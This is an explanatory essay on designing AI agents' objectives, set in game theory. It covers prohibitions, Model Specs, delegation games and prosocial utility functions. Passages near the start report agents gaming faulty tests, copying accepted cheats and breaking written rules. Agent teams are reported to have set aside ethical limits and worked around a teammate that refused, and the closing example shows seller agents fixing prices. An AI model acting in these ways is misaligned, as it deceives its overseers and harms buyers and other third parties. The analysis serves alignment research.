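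These results are evidence against giving agents a measurable aim and trusting them to pursue the goal behind it. They are also evidence against relying on written rules, since each of these agents broke one. Vaid offers two explanations: agents treat acceptance as permission, and the record shows them a method that works. In either case, an agent that follows a rule when tested alone may break it when other agents are present.

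Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem also followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the experiments do not show how far cheating would spread among agents that negotiate or trade.

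### Prohibitions, examples, approval and roles

A *fixed prohibition* rules out a kind of action whatever the agent expects to gain from it. The designer has to recognise the bad action in advance but need not work out how bad it is. Software outside the agent can also enforce some prohibitions, whereas it cannot simply block a bad outcome. For example, a delivery firm can keep customers' addresses out of the files its agent can open. But prohibitions permit everything nobody thought to forbid, which for the grid operator included loosening the safety thresholds.

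A designer can instead train an agent to imitate examples of what people do. Marklund and colleagues class this as a deontological objective because it scores the agent's actions rather than their results. A good imitator of careful people should be about as safe as they are, but it will not cure a disease that nobody knows how to cure. The examples also have to be good. In a study by Köbis and colleagues, about half the participants who trained a program chose examples that contained cheating, and Vaid's agents learned to cheat from one another.

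Under *approval of each step*, a person or another AI system judges every proposed action before the agent takes it. Training rewards the agent for approval and not for what happens later. The agent would then have no reason to alter a simulator unless it expected the judge to approve. But a judge who approves only moves that make sense to people would probably have rejected AlphaGo's 37th move. Approval also takes time. If an agent haggled over hundreds of small sales, reviewing every step would take more of its principal's time than the sales were worth. A designer could require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

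*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to utility functions for a different reason. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that these preferences shift with context, and that people may have no common scale for weighing some values against others. Someone without such a scale may neither prefer one of two outcomes nor be indifferent between them. This violates completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so no single utility function represents what that person wants.

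Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with *standards appropriate to its social role*. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards of that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would help negotiate the standards. For example, an agent that sells bicycles as an honest broker may keep the seller's lowest price secret, but it may not lie about the latch, even if the seller wants it to.

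A role can guide an agent in more situations than a list of prohibitions, because the agent can ask what a good broker would do in a case nobody foresaw. A role also protects people other than the principal. It helps less when no suitable role exists. Two agents that exchange flood records for rival delivery firms have no established profession to take their standards from, and the firms' customers are unlikely to help write new ones.

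*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that an AI system approximate the principles that the affected parties would agree on after a fair discussion, and use simpler approximations when time or computing power is short. To predict what they would agree on, though, an agent must usually estimate what each party stands to gain or lose, so it still needs some way to value outcomes.

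### How OpenAI and Anthropic mix rules, judgement and aims

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the structure. *Hard rules*, which neither developers nor users can override, are mostly prohibitions, for example on conduct that could contribute to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. *Defaults* apply until a developer or user asks for something else. For cases that need judgement, the Spec lists considerations to weigh. An agent should prefer reversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the task and avoid unpleasant surprises, but also finish the job quickly and well.

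The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, so a model can usually obey all of them by declining to act. Declining to act would not always satisfy Asimov's First Law, which also forbids a robot from allowing a human to come to harm through inaction.

OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, and does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. If models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Its models should therefore serve the aims of developers and users within the rules. OpenAI also doubts that more intelligent models would need only an instruction such as "be helpful and safe", because intelligence does not determine how to trade one value against another. It accepts that some detailed rules only made up for the limitations of earlier models.

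OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 put more emphasis on judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations that their instructions don't address. The new version groups its guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. That value therefore combines a rule about actions with a concern for outcomes.

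The change to OpenAI's Model Spec may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He had earlier described the Spec's structure as a "deontological chain of command" in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already included misread aims among its risks, with the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files.

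Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly combines non-negotiable "hard constraints" with behaviour that operators and users can adjust, according to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026), which studies a ban on defection as a commitment.

### What a prohibition costs and saves

Suppose a delivery firm's agent trades records with other firms, and its stated utility is the profit from each trade in thousands of dollars. A trade brings in 5 without customers' addresses and 8 with them. In one trade out of ten, the addresses are private, and sending them costs the firm 100 in fines and lost customers. The designer forgot to include this loss in the stated utility.

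| | Nine trades in ten | One trade in ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximise the stated utility** | 8 | −92 | −2 |
| **Same, but never send addresses** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Maximise the correct utility** | 8 | 5 | 7.7 |

The prohibition costs the firm 3 in an ordinary trade and saves it 97 in a bad one, so it is worthwhile if more than 3% of trades involve private addresses. The correct utility function would do better, but it requires the designer to know about the loss and the agent to recognise which addresses are private. A designer can write the prohibition without knowing the size of the fine.

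Rules about actions therefore work better when a designer can name a dangerous action but cannot quantify its harm, and when forbidding it loses little value. If private addresses appeared in only 1% of trades, the firm would average 7 without the prohibition and 5 with it. The prohibition also doesn't cover dangers the designer has not named. For example, the agent may still send a record of delivery times, which could reveal when a customer is usually out.

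The agent in the second row of the table already combines a rule with an aim. The rule changes Hibbard's equations only by making the agent look for the highest value among permitted actions instead of all available ones. The agent can still discover kinds of trade that its designer never imagined, but it can also discover ways around the rule. If addresses are worth an extra 3, the map coordinates of the same houses may be worth nearly as much, and a capable agent that maximizes only the stated utility will offer those.

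Prohibitions also become less absolute when the agent cannot be sure whether it is complying. Any large file might contain an address that somebody typed into the wrong column. An agent that must never risk sending an address could send almost nothing, so the designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable. This requires some of the weighing that the prohibition was supposed to avoid.

### Agents that are unsure of their objective

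Instead of forbidding addresses, the designer could build an agent that treats its stated utility as fallible evidence of what the principal wants. Marklund and colleagues suggest that such an agent could keep updating its objective by learning from the designer's feedback, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and picking up clues from its environment.

Suppose the agent can pay 1 to have a manager check whether the addresses in a trade are private. Let *s* be the probability it assigns to a hidden loss of 100. The expected values are:

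- Send the addresses: 8 − 100*s*
- Ask first, and send them only if they are not private: 8(1 − *s*) + 5*s* − 1 = 7 − 3*s*

If *s* is 0.1, sending is worth −2 and asking is worth 6.7, so the agent asks and does better than it would under the prohibition. But if *s* is below 1/97, or about 1%, it will send the addresses without asking. An agent that has never considered that addresses might be private puts *s* at 0 and never asks. Uncertainty therefore protects a principal only if the agent's doubts include the thing that the designer forgot, while the prohibition works even if the agent has no doubts. A designer can also combine the two by prohibiting the dangers they can name and having the agent ask about the rest. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to establish when continual updating would avert catastrophe.

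An agent that asks its principal also learns only what its principal wants. A seller who hears that hiding the faulty latch would bring in another $37 may tell the agent to hide it, and the choices of participants who turned the dial towards profit suggest that many would. Resolving the agent's uncertainty would then not help the buyer. To protect the buyer, somebody has to forbid the lie, hold the agent to the standards of an honest broker, or give the buyer's interests some weight in the agent's utility function.

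## Why can agents with well-chosen aims still fail each other?

An agent whose utility function is almost exactly right should get close to the best possible result when it works alone, but two such agents working together can get close to the worst, because each one's best choice depends on what the other does.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

Conitzer and Oesterheld show this with two agents that jointly provide a service. Each agent chooses the quality of its own part, from 0 to 7, without knowing the other's choice. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and people care only about the quality of the service. The agents value that quality too, but the one that chose the lower number also gets a bonus of 4. If they choose the same number, each gets a bonus of 2.

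When both choose 7, each has a utility of 7 + 2 = 9. But if the first agent expects the second to choose 7, it can choose 6 and get 6 + 4 = 10. If the second agent expects that, its best choice is 5, which gives it 5 + 4 = 9, while matching the 6 would give it only 8. The same reasoning leads all the way down:

| First agent's choice | Second agent's choice | First agent's utility | Second agent's utility |
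|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At 0, 0, neither agent can go lower, and an agent that raised its quality alone would get nothing instead of 2. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms, which consider only the learner's own utility, would also end up there.

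Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, this game has no dominant strategy. The best reply to 7 is 6, and the best reply to 3 is 2, so predicting the other agent's choice more accurately only helps an agent undercut it by one.

The agents' aims are close to what people want. In every outcome, each agent's utility is within 4 of the quality of the service, and both agents much prefer 7, 7 to 0, 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that adding more quality levels can make the alignment arbitrarily close to perfect. If quality ran from 0 to 1,000 and the bonus stayed at 4, the bonus would be 0.4% of the range. The agents would still undercut each other down to 0, and each would get 2 instead of 1,002.

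The size of the bonus compared with the whole range makes no difference because the agents choose only between a tie and one step below it, which lowers quality by 1 and adds a bonus of 2. If the bonus were less than 2, an agent would no longer gain by undercutting a tie by a whole point. But an agent that could lower its quality by a tenth of a point would still undercut for any bonus above 0.2, and in an open-ended setting an agent can often find a way to lower quality by a smaller amount.

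The first agent to undercut gains 1 and the other loses 3, so an agent that gave enough weight to the other's loss would stay at 7.

People rarely follow the reasoning to the end. The economist Kaushik Basu, who devised the game in 1994, reviews the experiments in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*. In one, students chose amounts between 80 and 200 cents, with a bonus for the lower choice and an equal penalty for the higher one. The average choice was 180 cents when the bonus was 5 cents, and 120 when it was 80. Over repeated rounds, choices fell towards 80 with the large bonus but rose towards 200 with the small one. Basu thinks altruism, socialisation and faulty reasoning guide most people's choices.

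Language models may have less of this protection. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models play several social dilemmas once each, including a Traveler's Dilemma with four levels. All the modern models they tested defected throughout.

### Serving a principal and cooperating with other agents

Conitzer and Oesterheld also suggest a second reading of the game, in which each agent perfectly serves its own group of people and the two groups want slightly different things. Neither agent then has the wrong aims, but the service still collapses, so an agent can serve its principal well and still fail to cooperate with other agents.

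*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of failure using a model called a *delegation game*. Each principal leaves every decision to its own agent. The agents act on their own utilities, and the principals receive the material payoffs. A *control* failure occurs when an agent departs from what its principal wants, and a *cooperation* failure occurs when the agents do not work well together.

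In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway and a beachfront road. A car's agent gets 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront. If both cars choose the same road, congestion costs each agent 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers have somewhat different tastes, and the first one likes the beachfront:

| First car | Second car | Agents' utilities | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' total |
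|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Motorway | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Beachfront | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

The motorway is the dominant strategy for both agents, so both cars take it and the passengers get a total of 5 when they could have had 10. Better control would solve this problem. If the first agent had its passenger's preferences, it would expect the other car to take the motorway and would choose the beachfront, for a payoff of 4 instead of 2. Better cooperation alone might not be enough. The agents could raise their own total from 6 to 8 by taking different roads, regardless of which car took which, but the passengers would get 10 in one arrangement and only 6 in the other.

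Sourbut and colleagues measure what can go wrong on four scales from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* (IA) is 1 if an agent has the same preferences as its principal and 0 if it has the opposite ones.
- *Individual capability* (IC) is 1 if an agent makes the best possible reply to what the others do, judged by its own utility, and 0 if it may make the worst.
- *Collective alignment* (CA) is 1 if all the agents have the same preferences, and falls as their preferences move away from whatever is best for the agents as a group.
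- *Collective capability* (CC) measures how well the agents overcome their selfish incentives. If they make no individual mistakes, it is 0 when they do no better than their worst Nash equilibrium and 1 when they reach the highest total utility available.

We have to put two utility functions on the same scale before comparing them, because doubling every utility or adding 10 to it leaves the preferences unchanged. In the road example, we can subtract each set's midpoint from its numbers, then divide them by the largest remaining absolute value. In the order of the table, the first agent's utilities become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's payoffs become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap between the two is 4/3, in the third outcome, and individual alignment is 1 minus half of that gap, or 1/3. The second agent's individual alignment is 5/6. Both agents make the best reply to each other,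 so their individual capability is 1, but they are stuck in their only equilibrium, so their collective capability is 0.

### How much the principals can lose

The main theorem limits the principals' loss, *L*, which is the difference between the highest average payoff they could have had and the average they get:

*L* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) × Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r* × [(*N* − *E*) + (1 − CC)(*B* − *N*)] + *R*

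The first term is the loss from poor control. It multiplies each agent's misalignment by *s*ᵢ, how much its principal has at stake, and adds up the results. Here *n* is the number of principals and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between preferences.

The square brackets contain the agents' own shortfall. *B* is the highest average utility they could reach, *N* is their average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and *E* is their average in the worst outcome that their individual mistakes allow. *N* − *E* is therefore the utility lost to mistakes, and (1 − CC)(*B* − *N*) is the utility lost to failing to cooperate. The number *r* converts the agents' utilities into the principals' payoffs.

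The remainder, *R*, arises when the agents' utilities weigh the principals differently than the principals' own payoffs do. Suppose one firm's agent counts its profit in cents and another's counts it in dollars. Each agent has exactly its principal's preferences, but if they cooperate to maximise their total utility, they will give up $99 of the second firm's money to earn the first firm $1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect alignment with principals and perfect capability guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

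For the two cars, *K* is 1, the passengers' stakes are 1 and 3, and poor control contributes 2 × (1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6), or about 2.33. If *r* is 2/3, the failure to cooperate and the remainder each contribute about 0.67. The passengers' average loss can therefore be at most 3.67, and it is actually 2.5.

Good control cannot make up for poor cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between the delivery firms, each agent has exactly its firm's preferences and makes the best possible reply, yet each firm gets 1 instead of 3. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, with other payoffs, the loss in such a game can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst conceivable results. They prove the same of the Traveler's Dilemma as the number of quality levels grows, even though collective alignment also approaches 1 and the agents lack only collective capability. But they define collective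 capability by how well the agents end up doing, so the theorem doesn't show a designer how to raise it.

Sourbut and colleagues also checked the theorem on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They held three of the measures at 0.9, varied the fourth, and generated 25 games at each value. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the bound became looser. The experiments support the mathematics, but because the payoffs were random, they are weak evidence about which failures are most common among real agents.

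### Testing one agent at a time

A developer who tests an agent alone can learn something about its individual alignment and capability. Sourbut and colleagues prove that these scores place no limit on the group's collective alignment or collective capability. Whatever values three of the four measures take, the fourth can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the game. An agent with perfect individual scores may therefore be in a group that cooperates perfectly or not at all.

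They also tried to estimate the measures from limited observations of 100 random games. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability means comparing the agents' results with ones they may never produce. An observer who has only seen the agents act as a group cannot tell how well each would do alone, or vice versa.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents served business goals better than single agents running on the same language model, but followed the model's ethical guidelines less closely. The experiments used 12 tasks. Ten were consulting jobs, such as raising a regional bank's profits, based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics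 than teams' proposals on a scale from 1 to 7, and 2.27 points higher when refusals were excluded.

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the division of labour, because an agent working on one narrow part tends to lose sight of ethical limits on the whole task. Refusals also had less effect in a team. When one agent declined to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. The researchers chose tasks that set profit against ethics, and do not claim every model shows the gap. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that no such study has shown that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The teams may therefore have magnified flaws that each agent already had.

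*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the whole system by running the agents together, as they will be deployed, over many rounds in a controlled environment. A company that runs all the agents can do this, but a delivery firm whose agent will deal with agents run by others can test it only with stand-ins. Good results with stand-ins do not guarantee good results with other partners.

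### If the agents had exactly the same aims

The undercutting arose because the agents' aims were only nearly right, and agents with identical aims would have no reason to undercut each other. If both agents in the Traveler's Dilemma valued only the quality of the service, neither could do better than choosing 7. Sourbut and colleagues prove more generally that when all agents have the same preferences, some outcome is best for all of them.

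Agents that share a good aim still have to coordinate to achieve it. Suppose the two hunters in the stag hunt both value their combined payoff, which is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare, and 3 if they split up. Both hunting hare is still a Nash equilibrium, because a hunter who switched alone would lower the total from 6 to 3. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from hunting stag and 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) from hunting hare, so stag is better only if *p* is above 3/8. The threshold was 3/4 when each hunter cared only about its own payoff. Sharing an aim therefore reduces how confident a hunter must be in its partner, but a hunter who thinks *p* is below 3/8 will still choose hare.

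Hammond and colleagues produced this kind of failure with two driving agents that shared the goal of letting an emergency vehicle through. They trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each convention works well if everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

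Communication can help, but agents have to use it well. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of coding agents to each add one of two compatible features to the same software. The agents could message each other at any time. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only about 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent building both features. Their messages were often vague or late, they broke promises about what they would change, and they misjudged what their partners were doing. Newer models have since replaced both. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same of conflicts between agents with different goals, which greater capability may make worse.

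Agents with different principals will usually have different goals, because their principals do. The two delivery firms could avoid their dilemma by giving both agents the aim of maximising the firms' combined profit. But each firm's agent would then give up $10 of the firm's money whenever doing so earned the rival $11.

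## Which utility functions make cooperation an agent's best choice?

An agent can prefer to cooperate even if it values a rival's money less than its own firm's. In the delivery firms' Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that shares its records lowers its own firm's payoff by 1 and raises the other firm's by 3, whatever the other agent does, so a modest weight on the other firm's payoff is enough to make sharing the agent's best choice. Economists have developed several utility functions that could have this effect, and the payoff table shows how strong each one has to be.

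### Altruism

An altruistic agent maximises

(1 − *w*) × its own principal's payoff + *w* × the other principal's payoff

where *w* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent is selfish, and at 1/2 it counts both principals equally. This is the simplest *prosocial utility function*, meaning one that gives weight to what others receive. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, note that Francis Edgeworth already allowed for such concerns in 1881. In the 1970s Gary Becker used altruism to show that a generous head of a family can benefit everyone in it, even if the others are selfish. Social psychologists call the way a person weighs the two payoffs their "social value orientation", and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) builds it into the rewards of learning agents.

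For the delivery firms, the sums are:

- If the other agent shares, sharing is worth 3 and withholding is worth 4(1 − *w*).
- If the other agent withholds, sharing is worth 4*w* and withholding is worth 1.

Sharing is better in both cases if *w* is above 1/4, so it becomes the dominant strategy. With *w* at 0.3, for example, sharing gives a utility of 3 rather than 2.8 in the first case and 1.2 rather than 1 in the second.

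The two cases have the same threshold only because sharing lowers the firm's own payoff by 1 in both. If mutual withholding gave each firm 2 instead of 1, an agent would need a *w* above 1/4 to share with an agent that shares, but above 1/2 to share with one that withholds. An agent with a *w* between these values would have to predict what the other will do, so it would need some idea of how altruistic the other is. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) points out that the standard analysis assumes players know each other's altruism exactly, which is rarely realistic outside a laboratory.

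The weight an agent must give to others' payoffs also depends on the number of agents. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, calculated how much weight players must put on their total payoff for an outcome that maximizes it to be a Nash equilibrium. Their formula differs slightly from the one used here, but they show that the common versions of altruism convert into one another. If ten delivery firms could each pay 1 to give every other firm 3, an agent would share at any *w* above 1/28, because sharing would benefit nine other firms. The threshold rises with the number of agents when they pay into a common fund that is doubled and divided equally. With four agents, each needs a *w* of at least 1/4 to contribute. With a hundred, each needs about 1/3, because almost none of an agent's own contribution comes back to it.

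### Kantian preference

A Kantian agent gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. With two agents, it maximises

(1 − *k*) × its own payoff + *k* × what its own payoff would be if the other agent acted the same way

where *k* also lies between 0 and 1. Jean-Jacques Laffont introduced Kantian consumers into economics in 1975, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, gave the mixture of self-interest and morality its present form, and they call an agent that has it *homo moralis*.

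If the other delivery agent shares, sharing is worth 3 and withholding is worth 4(1 − *k*) + 1*k*, or 4 − 3*k*, because each firm would get 1 if both withheld. If the other agent withholds, sharing is worth 3*k* and withholding is worth 1. Sharing is better in both cases if *k* is above 1/3.

Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, stress that *k* describes what an agent wants, not what it believes. A Kantian agent may share even when it is certain that the other player will withhold. The 3 in its calculation then comes from an outcome it knows will not happen. Its utility function therefore doesn't score outcomes alone, and Alger and Weibull describe such preferences as partly deontological. The designer still doesn't have to say which actions are good, because the agent works that out from the payoffs.

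Such an agent's choices depend on its circumstances. In Fosgerau and Weibull's model of a large population, a consumer buys a harmful product only if the benefit to them, net of the price, exceeds *k* times the environmental damage. If the net benefit is 3 and the damage is 10, a consumer with a *k* of 0.2 buys it and one with a *k* of 0.4 does not. If the price already includes a tax equal to the damage and the government returns the revenue to everyone, the revenue from each purchase offsets the harm to the population. A consumer who knows this decides as a selfish one would, whatever their *k* (as long as it is below 1). An agent that simply got satisfaction from not buying would still refuse.

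*Designed to Cooperate* (Loke, 2021) distinguishes two instructions that a designer might give a robot in a public space: "cooperate first" and "do what you would want all of us to do". In the stag hunt, both lead the hunters to pursue the stag. But if a rabbit were worth more than a share of the stag, hunters following the first instruction would still pursue the stag, while hunters following the second would each pursue a rabbit.

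Kantian preferences may have evolved. In Alger and Weibull's 2013 model, evolution favours a mixture of selfishness and morality when nobody can see anyone else's preferences. The stable value of *k* depends on how often people with the same preferences meet. If they tend to meet, a person who acts as they would want others to act often meets someone who does so too. This may help explain human morality, but a designer's agents may face quite different partners.

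The harder problem for a designer is defining "acting the same way". A buyer's agent and a seller's agent, for example, cannot copy each other's moves. The usual solution is to imagine that the agent might have had either role and to evaluate a complete strategy, such as "if selling, mention the faulty latch; if buying, pay promptly". In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Istrate (2021) considers fully Kantian agents (*k* = 1) and doubts that any practical definition covers all asymmetric games. He also shows that even in symmetric two-player games, finding the best common strategy can be computationally intractable if agents may choose at random.

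Acting alike can also be a mistake. Istrate discusses a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people may each send in their name, and someone wins a prize only if theirs is the only name. Nobody wins if everyone sends a name or if nobody does. The best common strategy is for each person to send a name with probability 1/20, but then exactly one name arrives only about 38% of the time. If the players could agree on a single entrant, that person would always win.

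### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999) wrote *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* to explain why people give up money to avoid unequal results. In the *ultimatum game*, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish person would accept any positive offer, but they report that people often refuse low ones and that most proposers offer 40% to 50% of the sum.

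In their formula for two people, a person's utility is

own payoff − α × (how far they are behind) − β × (how far they are ahead)

Economists often call α "envy" and β "guilt". Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that β is below 1, since someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead.

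If the other delivery agent shares, an inequity-averse agent gets 3 by sharing and 4 − 4β by withholding, so it shares if β is above 1/4. If the other withholds, the agent gets −4α by sharing and 1 by withholding, so it always withholds. With both weights at 1/2, the agents' utilities are:

| | Second agent shares | Second agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent shares** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **First agent withholds** | 2, −2 | 1, 1 |

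Mutual sharing and mutual withholding are now both Nash equilibria, as in the stag hunt. An agent should share only if it thinks the probability that the other will share is above 3/4. More envy raises this threshold, which reaches 5/6 when α rises to 1. If only one agent has enough guilt, mutual withholding is the only equilibrium.

Fehr and Schmidt show that the order of moves can make cooperation a selfish agent's best choice. If a selfish agent moves first and the second agent has a β above 1/4, the first agent knows that the second will copy its choice. The first agent therefore gets 3 by sharing and 1 by withholding, so it shares.

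Punishment can also encourage cooperation. In experiments Fehr and Schmidt collected, where people could contribute to a common fund, 73% of participants gave nothing in the final round. But when Fehr and Simon Gächter let participants pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% contributed everything they had in the final round. Without punishment, envy makes cooperation harder because contributors resent those who contribute nothing, but when punishment is possible, envy makes people willing to pay for it. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a single member who feels enough envy and guilt can make a whole group contribute, provided that punishing is cheap.

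An agent designed with this preference would sometimes refuse offers that benefit its principal. Suppose an agent with an α of 1 receives an offer worth $30 to its principal and $70 to the other side. Its utility from accepting is 30 − 40 = −10, so it refuses and its principal misses out on $30. Researchers who train agents with these preferences can set the weights on being behind and being ahead separately. In the dilemmas that *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies, aversion to being ahead makes an agent do its share of work that benefits everyone, such as cleaning.

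### Combining the preferences

Altruism and inequity aversion are closely related. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) sets out a single formula that covers altruism, inequity aversion and the Kantian preference. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion, α is the weight on being behind and β is the weight on being ahead. If α is −β, the formula becomes (1 − β) × own payoff + β × the other's payoff, which is altruism. An altruist is therefore like an inequity-averse agent that gains utility from being behind instead of losing it. This explains why an altruist keeps sharing with an agent that withholds, while an inequity-averse agent stops.

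Real people seem to have some of each of these motives. Lu and colleagues quote estimates from an experiment with 112 people, who on average had an α of 0.16, a β of 0.24 and a *k* of 0.10. In the delivery firms' game, neither the guilt weight (β) nor the Kantian weight (*k*) is large enough on its own to make sharing the best response to a sharer. Together, though, they reduce the value of withholding from a sharer to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.24 × 4 = 2.74, which is less than the 3 from sharing, so a person with exactly these weights would cooperate with a cooperator. However, individuals varied a lot around these averages. In the experiment's own games, many of which had less favourable payoffs, people answered cooperation with cooperation only 31% of the time.

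### Avoiding bad equilibria

In the Traveler's Dilemma, each agent gains by choosing a slightly lower quality than the other. Suppose both have chosen quality *q*, and each gives weight *w* to the other's payoff. An agent can then expect:

- (*q* + 2) if it stays at *q*;
- (1 − *w*)(*q* + 3) + *w*(*q* − 1) = *q* + 3 − 4*w* if it goes one lower;
- (1 − *w*)*q* + *w*(*q* + 4) = *q* + 4*w* if it goes higher, because the quality of the service stays the same and the other agent collects the bonus.

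An agent no longer gains by undercutting when *w* is above 1/4, the same threshold as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It gains by raising its quality alone only when *w* is above 1/2. When *w* is between 1/4 and 1/2, any quality level is a Nash equilibrium if all the agents choose it. Agents that start at 7 therefore stay there and get 9 each, while those that start at 0 stay there and get 2 each.

A weight above 1/2 would leave 7, 7 as the only equilibrium, but the agent would then care more about the other principal than about its own, which few principals would accept. Inequity aversion can't make 7, 7 the only equilibrium. A β above 1/4 stops the undercutting, but an agent that raised its quality alone would fall behind, so the pair can remain stuck at any quality level.

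Kantian agents need a larger weight, with *k* above 1/2, to stop undercutting each other. But they do not get stuck at the lowest level. If both agents are at 0, one that considers moving to 7 expects 0 × (1 − *k*) + 9*k*, which is better than the 2 it gets by staying if *k* is above 2/9. When *k* is between 1/2 and 2/3, the only matched levels that are equilibria are 6 and 7. When *k* is above 2/3, only 7 remains.

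The stag hunt shows the same difference. If the other hunter is certain to hunt hare, an altruist gets 3*w* by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so it hunts hare however much it cares about the other, because hunting stag alone would help nobody. A Kantian agent gets 4*k* by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so it hunts stag if *k* is above 3/4. Alger and Weibull (2017) prove more generally that in games where players gain by choosing the same thing, enough Kantian morality removes the worse equilibrium, but no amount of altruism does.

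A Kantian hunter who goes after the stag alone still catches nothing, and in larger groups, breaking from what the others do can leave them worse coordinated too. It can also lead them to a better outcome if they see the change and respond. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, many players follow a convention and could switch to another that is four times as valuable. A selfish player switches once a fifth of the others have, while a player with a *k* above 1/4 switches even if nobody else has. If at least a fifth of the players are moral enough to switch first, everyone eventually switches.

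Being Kantian does not help agents choose between equally good options. For example, two Kantian drivers who must both pull over to the same side have no reason to prefer left to right. Istrate shows that such agents can get the worst result in the game if they each pick a different action from among the best common actions.

### Whose outcomes count?

The sums so far include only the two principals. Suppose two sellers each have an agent that can charge $10 or $7 for an item that costs $4 to supply. Six buyers would pay up to $10 and another four would pay up to $7. Each buyer goes to the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the buyers equally if their prices match.

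| Prices | Each seller's profit | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' gain | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both $10 | 18, 18 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| One $10, one $7 | 0, 30 | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Both $7 | 15, 15 | 30 | 18 | 48 |

For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperating" means charging $10. Selfish agents both charge $7. Agents that maximise the sellers' joint profit both charge $10, which gains the sellers 6 and costs the buyers 18. Partial concern for the other seller is also enough, because neither agent gains by undercutting a price of $10 if each gives the other seller a weight above 2/5.

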